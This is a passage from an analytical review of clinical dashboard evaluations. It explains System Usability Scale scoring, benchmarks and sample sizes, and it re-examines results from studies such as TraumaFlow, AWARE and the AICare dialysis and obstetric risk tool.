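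Keeping the full record available is a safeguard only if doctors suspect that something is missing from the screen. The clinicians who tested AMP could open Epic whenever they wanted, but a doctor who finds an answer to every question they thought to ask on a short screen has no reason to look further.

### A trauma system that left workload unchanged

Tools that organise clinical work do not always make it feel lighter. TraumaFlow is a tablet system for the emergency treatment of severely injured patients. It takes the doctor through a series of questions, recommends steps from the German treatment guideline and fills in most of the case record. Earlier simulations had suggested that it reduced stress. In *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026) tested it on real patients at a trauma centre in Leipzig.

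The mean raw NASA-TLX score was 35.0 in 30 cases with TraumaFlow and 34.7 in 10 cases with the usual paper form. The published standard deviations imply that the true difference could be up to about 10 points in either direction. If the two groups were comparable, that rules out a reduction as large as the one in the 2011 trial, but not a modest benefit or harm.

The groups may not have been comparable, because Bruckelt and colleagues did not randomise the cases, and the patients and some of the doctors differed. The TraumaFlow doctors also had to complete the paper form afterwards. Ten of the 18 used the system only once, so they had little chance to get used to it.

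Some doctors found TraumaFlow too detailed, and some thought its frequent prompts and documentation requirements added to their effort. It prompted doctors for more information than the paper form did, and they recorded more. On average, they fully completed 20.5 of 25 items, compared with 18.4 on paper for the same patients.

Bruckelt, who watched the treatments, recorded 74 prompts recommending steps that the team had not yet taken or that conflicted with what it was doing. The team acted on 37% of them and might otherwise have forgotten those steps, which included placing a second intravenous line and checking tetanus vaccination. Another 47% led to no action or discussion, and 16% were wrong for the patient, such as a prompt to immobilise the neck of someone with no sign of a neck injury. If the useful prompts saved mental effort and the others added to it, an unchanged workload score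 is about what one would expect.

### The four-centre dashboard trial

Randomised evidence on hospital dashboards is scarce. The review *Clinical and economic impact of digital dashboards on hospital inpatient care* covers 70 studies, six of them randomised trials. Most of the others compared results before and after a hospital introduced a dashboard, and much else may have changed over the same period.

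The four-centre American trial that Khairat and colleagues planned is large by these standards. It tests AWARE, an intensive care dashboard from the same research group as the 2011 trial and AMP. Clinicians designed AWARE to sit on top of an existing record. The main outcome of an earlier pilot in working intensive care units, *The implementation of clinician designed, human-centered electronic medical record viewer* (2015), was the time staff spent gathering data before morning rounds. A different team runs the new trial, which is an advantage.

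Each participant reviews two simulated patients on their own hospital's EHR and two on AWARE, with one standard and one complex case on each. This balances case difficulty between the displays, which the group's earlier eye-tracking study did not do. Khairat and colleagues built the cases with the same data points in both systems. The EHRs sort them by type, such as laboratory results or drugs, whereas AWARE sorts them by body system and marks abnormal values in yellow or red. The trial therefore tests arrangement and colour while keeping the amount of data the same, so a better result with AWARE would not be evidence for removing data.

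The participants know their own EHR well and get only a brief demonstration of AWARE, which probably puts AWARE at a disadvantage. The researchers also wrote questions whose answers clinicians could reasonably find in the record. This makes the scoring fair, but again leaves out diagnoses that nobody thought to ask about.

According to the registry entry that Syfrah (2023) republishes, the trial finished in May 2025 with 113 participants, and its results appeared on ClinicalTrials.gov (NCT05937646) on 5 May 2026. One main outcome, the number of "fatigue instances", warrants caution because the researchers count an instance whenever a participant's pupil shrinks to more than 1.5 standard deviations below that person's own average on that display.

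If pupil sizes follow a normal curve, about 7% of the readings will fall below such a threshold however tired the person is. A participant who spends six minutes on a case instead of three will then tend to have about twice as many instances. A display that tired people evenly throughout would lower their average pupil size, and the threshold with it, so the extra fatigue might not register. The trial's measures of time, mouse clicks and correct answers do not have this problem.

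## How the System Usability Scale is scored and interpreted for clinical tools

Users complete the System Usability Scale (SUS) by agreeing or disagreeing with ten short statements about the system itself, whereas the NASA-TLX is about a task.

John Brooke wrote the System Usability Scale (SUS) in the mid-1980s to test office software at the computer company Digital Equipment. In his retrospective, *SUS*, he explains that the questionnaire had to be short because each customer had less than half an hour in the laboratory. Twenty colleagues, from secretaries to programmers, used 50 candidate statements to rate two programs, one very easy to use and one almost impossible to use. Brooke's team kept ten statements whose answers were closely correlated, with absolute correlations of 0.7 to 0.9. The 1996 chapter that introduced the scale to a wider public reported no test of reliability or validity,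 according to *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (HRI Scale Database, 2025). Other researchers did that testing later. For example, Brooke cites a correlation of 0.79 between SUS scores and those of a longer usability questionnaire.

### The ten items and the scoring rule

Users answer each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements praise the system and the even-numbered ones criticise it. The scoring rule turns every answer into 0 to 4 points, with 4 always the most favourable:

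odd items: points = answer − 1

even items: points = 5 − answer

SUS score = sum of the points × 2.5

The table applies the rule to an imaginary nurse and gives the statements in shortened form.

| Item | Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would like to use it frequently | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | It is unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | I would need technical support to use it | 3 | 2 |
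| 5 | Its functions are well integrated | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | It is very cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | I felt very confident using it | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | I had to learn a lot before I could start | 3 | 2 |

The points add up to 26, and 26 × 2.5 gives a score of 65. One step on any item moves the score by 2.5, so an individual can score 65 or 67.5 but nothing in between.

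Researchers who forget to reverse the even items still get a plausible-looking score. If they subtract 1 from all ten answers, the nurse's score falls to 50. A user who loves the system (5 on every odd item, 1 on every even item) and a user who hates it (the reverse) would also both get 50, instead of 100 and 0.

Real data show the same effect. In *Effective Use of Mobile Electronic Medical Records by Medical Interns*, 15 interns rated a task in a mobile version of their hospital's record. Their average answer was 3.1, which looks neutral on a scale from 1 to 5, but their average SUS score was 81.67. Without the reversal, the same answers would have given a score of about 52.

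Users also make mistakes. A doctor who likes a system but absent-mindedly marks 5 instead of 1 for "very cumbersome" lowers its score by 10 points. Brooke alternated positive and negative statements so that people would read each one rather than agree with everything. Jeff Sauro and James Lewis later found errors by both users and researchers, and proposed a version with ten positive statements. Brooke accepts this as an option but points out that the original has far more research behind it.

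Users who cannot answer an item should mark the centre of the scale. The online *System Usability Scale (SUS) Score Calculator* (StuartAffect, 2020) repeats this instruction. If an answer is still missing, researchers can enter a 3, or add up the other nine items and multiply by 100/36 instead of 2.5. In large samples, leaving out any one item this way changes the average by less than a point.

Suppose the nurse skips item 1, which asks about wanting to use the system "frequently", because it doesn't suit an emergency screen. The score is 62.5 if researchers fill in the blank with a 3, and 63.9 if they calculate it from the other nine items. If a spreadsheet treats the blank as 0, item 1 contributes −1 points and the score falls to 55. A blank even-numbered item treated the same way would contribute 5 points, more than the best possible answer earns. Researchers should report which method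 they use.

### Averages, percentiles, grades and adjectives

A score of 65 is hard to interpret on its own, so evaluators usually compare it with 68, the average that Sauro and Lewis calculated from 446 studies with about 5,000 individual responses. Percentile ranks are based on similar collections of scores. A product with an average score of 68 ranks at the 50th percentile, and one with 69 at about the 53rd.

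There are two ways to convert SUS scores to letter grades. Sauro and Lewis grade on a curve based on the average scores of 241 industrial studies, so products near the middle get a C and the top 4% or so get an A+. Aaron Bangor, Philip Kortum and James Miller instead used the American school scale, where 90 or more is an A and anything below 60 is an F. They also had users choose an adjective for the product they had just rated. Products called "OK" averaged about 51, "good" ones about 71 and "excellent" ones about 86. They classed scores below about 50 as "not acceptable", scores above about 70 as "acceptable" and those in between as "marginal".

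| Average score | Percentile | Curved grade | School grade | Nearest adjectives | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.9 | 9 | F | F | Poor to OK | Not acceptable |
| 57 | 22 | D | F | OK to good | Marginal |
| 63 | about 35 | C− | D | OK to good | Marginal |
| 68 | 50 | C | D | OK to good | Marginal |
| 78.7 | about 84 | B+ | C | Good to excellent | Acceptable |

An average product therefore gets a C on one scale and a D on the other. Readers can't be sure what a letter grade means unless the paper names the scale.

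A score of 68 is 68% of the available points. It does not mean that 68% of users were satisfied, that they completed 68% of their tasks or that the product beats 68% of others. About half of all products score below 68 because it is an average. It is not a pass mark, since a product could match the average and still be hard to use if most other products were too. Sauro and Lewis did not derive it from errors or injuries, so it cannot be used to tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

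Even so, medical papers often treat a score of 68 as a standard. *Implementation of major trauma app* describes 68 as "internationally validated as the standard of acceptable usability" and reports a score of 68.4 from 19 users. Both scores are only marginal on the acceptability bands.

The choice of label can reverse a conclusion. Dachena, Gatta and colleagues (2026), in *An Interactive Digital Dashboard for Patient Monitoring and Management*, tested a dashboard for staff who plan the discharge of frail patients at a large hospital in Rome. After three months of use, all 15 members of the unit rated it, giving an average score of 61.5. In the methods section, the researchers write that scores below 70 indicate "poor usability", but in the results they describe 61.5 as "OK to good". The individual items are more informative. Staff tended to disagree that the dashboard was unnecessarily complex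 (an average answer of 2.1), but they did not quite agree that it was easy to use (2.8).

At a hospital in Addis Ababa, 61.0% of physicians agreed that their record system was user-friendly, yet 62.7% of respondents' SUS ratings were "poor or awful", according to *Physicians’ Perceptions of, and Satisfaction with, Electronic Medical Record Systems*. One likely reason is that many physicians also agreed with criticisms of the system, including 43.3% who had concerns about inconsistency.

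### The right comparison for a clinical tool

The average of 68 comes mostly from products outside medicine, so Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022) examined whether it holds for health apps in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*. They collected 117 scores from 19 papers. The average was 76.64, but more than half of the scores were for physical activity apps, which averaged 83.28. Nearly all of those came from one study of the most popular apps on the market. The 51 scores for other kinds of apps averaged 68.05 (95% interval 64.1 to 72.0).

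Hyzy and colleagues conclude that 68 is a suitable benchmark for health apps. The interval supports this to within about four points, but the near-perfect match depends on leaving out the highest-scoring category. The remaining categories range from 61.3 for first aid, resuscitation and choking apps to 71.3 for self-management apps. Many of the scores come from only a few raters, and researchers may be less willing to publish poor scores.

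A newer review, *Usability of Mobile Health Apps from the Patient Perspective* (Bosoni, Pe and colleagues, 2026), searched for studies up to September 2025 and found a higher mean score, 76.37, across the 50 that used the SUS. The two reviews cover different apps, so the eight-point gap does not show that health apps have improved. Patients who try an app on their phones are also a poor comparison for clinicians who must use a hospital system all day.

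Clinicians rate their electronic health records (EHRs) much lower. Melnick, Dyrbye and colleagues (2019), in *The Association Between Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability and Professional Burnout*, analysed responses from 870 US physicians who answered all ten items in 2017 and 2018. The average score was 45.9 (95% confidence interval about 44.4 to 47.4), and 84.2% of the physicians scored their EHR below 68. Only 17% of those invited took part in the main survey, but a follow-up of non-respondents found similar levels of burnout, which makes a large bias from unhappy volunteers less likely.

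Vendors report much higher scores than physicians give the same kind of software. US certification rules require vendors to test their products with users, and *Evaluating Improvements and Shortcomings in Clinician Satisfaction With Electronic Health Record Usability* (Gomes and Ratwani, 2019) found an average score of 75.0 across 27 vendors' reports, 29 points above the physicians' average. Vendors choose the test users and tasks, and they test the product before a hospital has adapted it. A hospital's own staff are therefore likely to give the product a lower score than the vendor reported.

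Newer surveys outside the United States also found low scores, though not uniformly. In a national survey, more than 1,500 British emergency doctors rated 15 systems (HIT Consultant). *EMR usability and patient safety* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median score was 53 and that the systems ranged from 35 to 65. It also cites a survey of German ophthalmologists, who gave their systems an average score of 66, with a range from 32 to 87.

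Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 1,933 Swiss physicians, whose ratings averaged 52% of the maximum. They used a different questionnaire, so this result is not comparable to a SUS score of 52. In a subset of 18 hospital sites, 38% of the variation in ratings was between products and 51% (95% interval 28% to 74%) was between hospitals that used the same product. Much of what clinicians rate is apparently their own hospital's version of the software, including its settings, speed and support.

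Most users may be satisfied with a system even if its SUS score is low. In *Electronic Health Record Usability, Satisfaction, and Burnout for Family Physicians* (2024), 65% of 2,067 US family physicians said they were very or somewhat satisfied with their EHR. Family physicians had been among the harsher raters in the survey by Melnick and colleagues four years earlier. Their EHRs may have improved since then, but people can also be fairly satisfied with a system they find cumbersome.

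For a new clinical tool, the most useful comparison is usually the system its users have now, rated by the same people. In *Electronic Source Data Transcription for Electronic Case Report Forms in China*, fifteen clinicians and research staff rated a new tool that copies data from the hospital record into the forms for a clinical study. They gave it 63.0, which is below average for software in general but about 13 points higher than the 50.3 they gave the hospital record.

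That comparison has weaknesses. The ten clinicians gave the new tool 59.8, while the five research staff gave it 69.5, and the paper does not report how each group rated the hospital record. It also gives no interval for the difference. Still, the comparison provides a baseline for the new tool's score. The Rome study had no such baseline because staff never rated the shared Excel file that the dashboard replaced on the SUS, so it is unclear whether 61.5 was an improvement.

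### Burnout and workload

In the 2019 survey, each additional SUS point was associated with 3% lower odds of burnout (odds ratio 0.97, 95% interval 0.97 to 0.98), after Melnick and colleagues adjusted for working hours, specialty, nights on call and other differences between physicians. About 46% of the physicians had at least one symptom of burnout. For a physician with that probability of burnout, 3% lower odds corresponds to a probability of about 45%. If the pattern held over ten points, the probability would be about 39% to 41%.

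Like the survey by Merriweather and colleagues, this one cannot establish cause. Exhausted physicians may judge everything more harshly, including the EHR. A badly run hospital may also have a poorly configured EHR and worn-out staff. SUS scores accounted for 5.8% of the variation in burnout scores, and some specialties did not fit the pattern. Emergency physicians, for example, had a high risk of burnout but rated their EHRs more favourably than radiologists did.

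*Perceived Electronic Health Record Usability as a Predictor of Task Load* (Melnick, Harry and colleagues, 2020) used the same survey to examine workload, measured as the sum of four of the six NASA-TLX scales, with a range of 0 to 400. Each additional SUS point was associated with a workload score 0.57 points lower, so a record that scored 20 points higher on the SUS would be associated with a workload score only about 11 points lower. Usability explained 3% of the variation in workload.

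The link is probably this weak because the physicians rated a whole working day, which includes patients, procedures and colleagues as well as software. The result is weak evidence of how closely a SUS score would follow the workload of one task on one dashboard. Melnick and colleagues also fitted a model in which poor usability raises workload, which then raises burnout. The data are consistent with that order but do not rule out others.

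### How many raters a score needs

An average from a few clinicians can differ a good deal from the average that a larger group would give. The usual 95% interval is:

mean ± t × SD ÷ √n

Here n is the number of raters, SD is the standard deviation (how widely their scores spread), and t is a multiplier close to 2 for large samples and larger for small ones.

A diabetes dashboard from Tandil, Argentina, shows how much this matters. López, Irazola and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record–Integrated Quality Dashboard for Diabetes Care*, report an average of 78.7 (SD 9.4) from nine health workers. With nine raters, t is 2.31, and the margin is 2.31 × 9.4 ÷ 3, or 7.2 points. The interval runs from 71.5 to 85.9. On the curved scale, the dashboard could deserve anything from a C+ to an A+. (Nine complete questionnaires can average 78.6 or 78.9 but not 78.7, so the paper probably contains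 a small slip. It is too small to affect the interval.)

López and colleagues also report that eight of the nine raters gave scores above the "acceptability threshold" of 68. The ninth gave 67.5, the closest score to 68 that the questionnaire allows, so counting raters above and below the threshold treats a half-point shortfall as a fail.

The whole interval lies above 68, which is modest evidence that similar users would rate the dashboard above average. However, the formula accounts only for random sampling error. The researchers recruited the raters through institutional contacts and had them explore the dashboard for a week without set tasks. Nobody logged what they opened, so some may have rated a system they had barely used.

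To find the sample size for a margin of 5 points, one can turn the formula round:

n ≈ (1.96 × SD ÷ 5)²

The number of raters needed to estimate a mean SUS score to within 5 points, at 95% confidence, depends heavily on how much the raters disagree. It is 14 with the SD of 9.4 from Tandil, 38 with the 15.7 from Rome, and 74 with the 21.9 from the US physicians. Each figure should be about three higher because t is slightly larger than 1.96 in samples of this size. If the 16 clinicians who tested AICare disagreed as much as those in Rome, the margin would be about 8 points.

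Brooke cites research by Tullis and Stetson in which 8 to 12 users were enough for reliable results. The two figures are compatible because a small group may be able to tell a good system from a bad one without estimating either score to within 5 points. *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting* (Clark, Dabkowski and colleagues, 2021) covers how to report uncertainty for very small samples, where a few unusual raters can distort the interval.

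The 15 raters in the Rome study were the entire unit, so their average needs no interval when it is used only to describe what that unit thought at the time. An interval of about 53 to 70 is relevant when another hospital wants to estimate what its own staff might think.

### What the ten items leave out

None of the scale's ten statements mentions patients, so a clinician can give the highest score to a dashboard that is clear and consistent but displays the wrong patient's potassium. The scale also has no item on whether the user found all the important information. The "well integrated" item is about the functions within the system, so clinicians may agree with it even if the system interrupts the ward round.

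Overreliance on AI advice could raise a SUS score because item 9 measures how confident users felt. A doctor who accepts a wrong prediction without hesitation may feel very confident and give the top rating, which adds 4 points to the sum, or 10 to the final score. A colleague who stops to check the prediction may feel less sure and give a lower rating.

Brooke did not intend people to rely on the scale this heavily. Before working on office software, Brooke had studied displays for industrial operators and decision support for doctors. In that work, the main measures were whether people reached the right conclusion, how much effort it took and how many mistakes they made, because errors could be serious. Users' opinions mattered more for office systems, since unpopular software needed more support and was harder to sell. The SUS was also not meant to diagnose problems. If a system scored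 badly, Brooke's team watched the video recordings to find out why.

A dashboard can score well and still lack information its users want. The diabetes dashboard averaged 78.7, but seven of the nine raters wanted figures broken down by health centre or neighbourhood to show them where care was falling short. A questionnaire score also doesn't measure how often users make mistakes. Schwappach and colleagues cite tests of two record systems common in Switzerland, in which physicians made errors in 27% to 40% of routine tasks, depending on the system and hospital.

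Several studies suggest that satisfaction does not reliably show how well people work with a clinical system. In *Design and validation of a new Healthcare Systems Usability Scale (HSUS)*, Ghorayeb, Darbyshire and colleagues (2023) describe an evaluation of decision support for chronic pain in which the SUS scores did not match the behaviour researchers observed. In another evaluation, clinicians scored a system as usable but said in interviews that it was unintuitive, that it disrupted their work and that they had trouble finding the information they needed. These individual cases do not give a correlation, but they agree with the trial of the Mayo Clinic's multipatient viewer, where perceived workload fell sharply without a clear reduction in errors.

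However, a study of 112 US hospitals by David Classen and colleagues found that hospitals whose staff rated the EHR as more usable also tended to do better on a safety test of the EHR, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Health Record Usability Tied to Patient Safety* (2023). The study did not use the SUS, and it compared hospitals rather than individual users. A hospital with a capable IT department may have both a safer system and happier staff, even if the clinicians who like the system best make as many errors as their colleagues.

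Usability ratings can also differ from people's preferences. In *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026), seven medical students compared explanations of AI risk predictions. Six preferred the version that quoted evidence from the patient's record and showed how much each item contributed. Yet the students rated it less usable than a simpler written explanation, perhaps because it took more effort to interpret. They could not check either version against the full record, so their preferences and ratings do not show which was more accurate.

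### Questionnaires made for health care

Ghorayeb and colleagues developed the Healthcare Systems Usability Scale (HSUS) to cover some of these gaps. Its 22 items form four subscales: patient safety and decision effectiveness (seven items), workflow integration (six), work effectiveness (five) and user control (four). A hospital can therefore see that a tool is easy to operate but fits badly into the working day, whereas the SUS would combine both in one number or miss the second.

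The researchers interviewed ten health professionals about the wording and then tested the items on 78 staff at two hospitals in Oxford. Answers were consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha 0.914, where 1 is the maximum). But 78 people is a small sample for determining how 22 items group together, and all of them worked for the same hospital trust. The HSUS also lacks the hundreds of earlier studies used to convert a SUS score to a percentile rank.

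The Health Information Technology Usability Evaluation Scale (Health-ITUES) has 20 items on the quality of working life, usefulness, ease of use and user control. Researchers adapt the wording to the task, so they can ask whether a dashboard helps with adjusting dialysis instead of whether "the system" is easy to use. This makes the answers more specific but harder to compare between products. The model behind the questionnaire can also guide interviews. In *A Clinical Decision Support Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening*, physicians worked through tasks such as completing a safety plan and answered interview questions based on the model before they filled in the SUS, so the interviews could help explain the score.

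The Swiss questionnaire used more specific items. Among hospital physicians, 60% could easily remember how to use their record system, but only 42% could quickly find the patient information they needed and 39% thought the system helped to prevent errors. A hospital could act on those answers, for example by improving the search function before spending money on more training.

These questionnaires still record opinions, so researchers have to count missed findings separately, as they do with the NASA-TLX.

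## A dashboard tested with 16 clinicians: the AICare study

Zhu and colleagues tested several of the steps between screen design and reliance in one experiment. Sixteen clinicians assessed patients using AICare and, for comparison, a plain summary of the record. The researchers collected ratings of usability, workload, trust and confidence, and recorded times, answers and on-screen actions. However, the accuracy results come from only eight of the 16 clinicians, and some of the findings about junior clinicians come from three.

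### The system and the experiment

AICare has four modules: a risk curve, a ranked list of clinical features, a written summary and a comparison with other patients. In early interviews, clinicians had rejected a single risk score because it did not show how the disease had developed, so the developers chose a model that could plot risk over time. When a clinician hovers over a visit on the curve, a box shows the exact risk and laboratory values. Clicking a feature draws its past values over the curve. Each click can add another line, so the clinician partly decides how crowded the chart gets.

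The size of a marker on the curve is hard to interpret on its own. In *Mortality prediction with adaptive feature importance recalibration for peritoneal dialysis patients*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how an earlier version of the model weighted each feature. That version gave albumin the least weight at about 32 g/L, and more weight the further albumin was from that value in either direction. If the current model behaves the same way, a large albumin marker could mean either a dangerously low value or a reassuringly high one, and a clinician has to read the value itself to know which.

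The obstetric version of AICare, which predicts birth before 37 weeks in women carrying twins, is less accurate than the kidney version. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, the kidney model ranks them correctly about 90% of the time and the obstetric model 74%.

Eight of the clinicians worked in nephrology at a large regional hospital in Xuzhou. The other eight worked at Peking University Third Hospital in Beijing, five in nephrology and three in obstetrics. The 16 ranged from medical students to chief physicians and included two nurses. After ten minutes of training, each assessed ten real, anonymised patients, five with AICare and five with the static summary. Nine started with AICare and seven with the summary. For each patient, they chose one of four risk bands and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model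 was wrong.

In this crossover design, each clinician used both displays, so a generous or harsh rater does not distort the difference between them. But the displays differed in several ways. The summary contained the same core data as AICare but lacked its predictions, interactive charts and written advice. Workload might fall with AICare because a curve is easier to read than a table, or because AICare suggests an answer.

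The static summary was also not the record system the clinicians use at work. They completed the SUS only for AICare, so its score has no baseline. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, and several of the paper's authors work at the two hospitals, so some participants may have been rating a system their colleagues helped build.

### Lower workload and higher confidence

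The mean raw NASA-TLX score fell from 47.5 with the summary to 41.6 with AICare (p = 0.023). If Zhu and colleagues ran this test on the scores themselves rather than on ranks, which they used for some data, the p-value implies a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points for the drop. The 6-point drop is about a third of the one Ahmed and colleagues found in the 2011 intensive care trial.

AICare displayed more content than the summary did, but the clinicians found the task less demanding with it. This counts against the simple rule that more content means more effort. One resident found the risk trends "very intuitive" compared with reading tables, which suggests that the charts helped, but the experiment cannot separate the charts' effect from that of the predictions.

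Clinicians' mean confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 (p = 0.018). Zhu and colleagues attribute this to clinicians being able to inspect the evidence behind a prediction and compare it with their own view. A chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison". That is a plausible account of the interviews, but people may also feel surer simply because a computer agrees with them. Higher confidence is an improvement only if clinicians' answers also get better.

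There are too few accuracy results to settle that. Zhu and colleagues report them only for the eight clinicians in Xuzhou, who gave 25 correct answers out of 40 with the summary and 29 out of 40 with AICare (p = 0.619). An answer counted as correct if the estimated risk was above 50% for a patient who died or below 50% for one who survived, so estimates of 45% and 5% for a patient who died counted as equally wrong.

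The choice of patients may also have made the task unusual. In the records Ma and colleagues used, only about 9% of clinic visits fell within a year of the patient's death, but in the experiment, five of the ten Xuzhou patients had the bad outcome. Clinicians who relied on their everyday expectations would tend to underestimate the risk.

Zhu and colleagues report that the model itself was right for 8 of the 10 Xuzhou patients, but their other figures do not fit those patients. They report that it detected 66.7% of deaths, which is impossible with five deaths. The figures fit three deaths and seven survivors, the mix among the Beijing kidney patients, so the researchers may have confused the two sets. If only three patients died, answering "low risk" every time would have been right for seven patients, one fewer than the model.

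Clinicians took 113 seconds per case with the summary and 118 with AICare (p = 0.774). Only 12 clinicians had usable screen recordings, and the true difference could be as much as roughly half a minute in either direction.

### The usability score, recalculated

The mean SUS score was 63.91 (SD 13.72), about four points below the general average of 68. With 16 raters, the 95% interval runs from 56.6 to 71.2, which is a D to a C+ on the curved grading scale. Similar clinicians might well rate AICare below average, but they could also rate it average.

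Zhu and colleagues write that many participants found the interface unnecessarily complex and cumbersome. They base this on item scores of 45.31 and 35.94 out of 100, which they label as reversed, so that a low number would mean a bad rating. That label is inconsistent with their total score. Readers can repeat the calculation below, which is not in the paper, from the published item averages.

Each answer is worth up to 4 points, so 16 clinicians can give an item at most 64. The table reverses the published figures for the even-numbered items, on the assumption that they measure raw agreement with the criticism in each item.

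| Item | Published figure | Score after reversal | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Would use frequently | 71.88 | 71.9 | 46 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 45.31 | 54.7 | 35 |
| 3. Easy to use | 73.44 | 73.4 | 47 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 51.56 | 48.4 | 31 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 71.88 | 71.9 | 46 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 45.31 | 54.7 | 35 |
| 7. Quick to learn (15 answers) | 80.00 | 80.0 | 48 |
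| 8. Cumbersome | 35.94 | 64.1 | 41 |
| 9. Felt confident | 60.94 | 60.9 | 39 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot | 35.94 | 64.1 | 41 |

The points add up to 409, and 409 × 2.5 ÷ 16 gives the published score of 63.91. This match also depends on counting the one missing answer, on item 7, as zero points. Replacing it with the neutral answer, as the scoring instructions recommend, would give 64.22. If the even-numbered figures were already reversed, as the label indicates, the points would add up to 363 and the score would be about 57.

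On this reading, average agreement that AICare was cumbersome was 35.9 out of 100, or about 2.4 on the original scale from 1 to 5. Participants therefore leaned towards disagreeing, the opposite of what the paper reports. Alternatively, the item figures may have been reversed as labelled, and the researchers may have reversed them again when they calculated the total. The true score would then be about 57. But this would mean participants agreed both that AICare was quick to learn and that they had to learn a lot before using it, so it is more likely that the figures were mislabelled.

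Complexity remains one of the weaker items after the correction, at 54.7. Nobody strongly disagreed that AICare was unnecessarily complex. Inconsistency also scored 54.7, and the need for technical support scored lower, at 48.4. Participants had ten minutes of training, so they may reasonably have expected to need help.

The interviews and comments are better evidence about density than these scores. Four clinicians criticised the risk chart when several indicators were drawn over it, calling it "messy", "too narrow" or "overwhelming". They came from all three departments and included two residents and a chief physician. A nurse also suggested making the main curve more prominent to avoid information overload.

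The two residents who complained seem to have liked the risk curve and disliked the lines on top of it. One called the trend charts "easy to understand", and the other said he looked at the overall risk curve first. A designer could limit how many indicators appear together without removing any data from the record.

Other complaints had little to do with density. A chief physician in Xuzhou noticed that the written summary had flagged digestive disease in a patient whose record showed none. Another, in Beijing, distrusted the model when it prioritized cystatin C, a measure of kidney function, in a context where that contradicted conventional knowledge. She also called the written advice "boilerplate". Contradictions like these could lower the ratings for consistency and confidence even on an uncluttered screen.

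### Fewer data at the best-rated site

The Xuzhou clinicians gave AICare a much higher SUS score than the two Beijing departments did. Their patients also had the smallest records.

| | Xuzhou, kidney | Beijing, kidney | Beijing, obstetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean SUS (95% interval) | 72.19 (62 to 83) | 56.00 (43 to 69) | 55.00 (33 to 77) |
| Features that change between visits | 33 | 66 | 50 |
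| Average visits per patient | 6.5 | 19.2 | 12.0 |
| Changing values in an average record | about 210 | about 1,270 | about 600 |
| Workload with the summary | 40.3 | 55.7 | 52.9 |
| Workload with AICare | 31.9 | 52.1 | 49.8 |

The eight Beijing clinicians averaged 55.6, 16.6 points below the Xuzhou average (95% interval about 5 to 28). These intervals are rough, as Clark and colleagues warn for such small groups, but the gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

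Information density is one possible explanation. More features make the ranked list longer, and more visits add points to every line of the chart. But the pattern is inconsistent. The average kidney record in Beijing contains about twice as many changing values as the average obstetric record, yet the two departments gave almost the same score. These record sizes are also averages for each department's whole dataset, so the ten patients in the experiment may have had more or less data.

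Clinicians in Xuzhou used AICare only with the smaller records and those at the Beijing hospital only with the larger ones, so any other difference between the two hospitals could produce the same gap. The Beijing hospital is a top-tier national centre, where clinicians may see more complex patients or be used to better software. They also rated themselves as more familiar with AI (an average of 3.6 out of 5, against 2.4 in Xuzhou), which might make them harder to impress.

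The raters also differed by specialty, and all three obstetric raters used a less accurate model for a different medical problem. One of them found the written advice poorly suited to obstetrics and wanted explicit risks at set points such as 28 or 34 weeks of pregnancy, which a shorter list would not have provided.

Seniority also differed, since four of the five Beijing nephrology clinicians were students, interns or residents, but it probably explains only part of the gap. If every junior had given the overall junior average and every senior the overall senior average, Xuzhou would have been about 3 points ahead of Beijing nephrology rather than 16. Obstetrics, where all three raters counted as senior, would have had the highest average.

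Xuzhou clinicians reported 13 to 15 points less workload than those in Beijing, even with the static summary. Either their patients were easier to assess or they tended to give milder ratings, and neither explanation depends on AICare's layout. Workload also fell by 8.5 points in Xuzhou but only 3 to 4 in Beijing, though none of these drops was significant on its own. If AICare's main benefit were condensing large records, it should have helped most where the records were largest.

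Zhu and colleagues treat information density as a cause of friction, but they have shown only that several clinicians disliked one crowded chart. The study does not establish that density lowered the SUS score or made people work harder. Testing this would require the same clinicians to assess similar patients on versions of AICare that differed only in how much they displayed.

### Junior and senior clinicians

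Zhu and colleagues define junior clinicians as those with up to five years of experience. Their table of participants lists five such clinicians, one of them in Xuzhou, but their results include seven juniors, three of them in Xuzhou. Unless the table is wrong, at least two of the Xuzhou clinicians classed as junior had more than five years of experience.

The error matters most for the screen recordings. All three juniors with usable recordings came from Xuzhou, so they are the same three whose accuracy the researchers measured. In the table below, brackets show the number of people, and arrows show the change from the static summary to AICare.

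| Measure | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| SUS | 59.6 (7) | 67.2 (9) |
| Usefulness, 0–100 | 84.8 (7) | 75.7 (9) |
| Trust, 1–7 | 4.9 (7) | 5.4 (9) |
| Workload | 51.5 → 45.7 (7) | 44.4 → 38.4 (9) |
| Confidence, 1–5 | 3.00 → 3.69 (7) | 3.51 → 3.73 (9) |
| Seconds per case | 111 → 75 (3) | 114 → 132 (9) |
| Paging through the list | 0.93 (3) | 2.04 (9) |
| Hovering over the curve | 0.60 (3) | 2.13 (9) |
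| Comparing the two views | 0.40 (3) | 1.69 (9) |
| Correct answers | 11 → 9 of 15 (3) | 14 → 20 of 25 (5) |

Junior clinicians rated AICare more useful than senior clinicians did, but less usable. Less experienced clinicians may benefit more from a suggested interpretation but find the screen harder to use. Both differences are uncertain, however. Seniors' SUS scores were 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from about 22 points higher to 7 points lower, and the interval for usefulness also includes zero.

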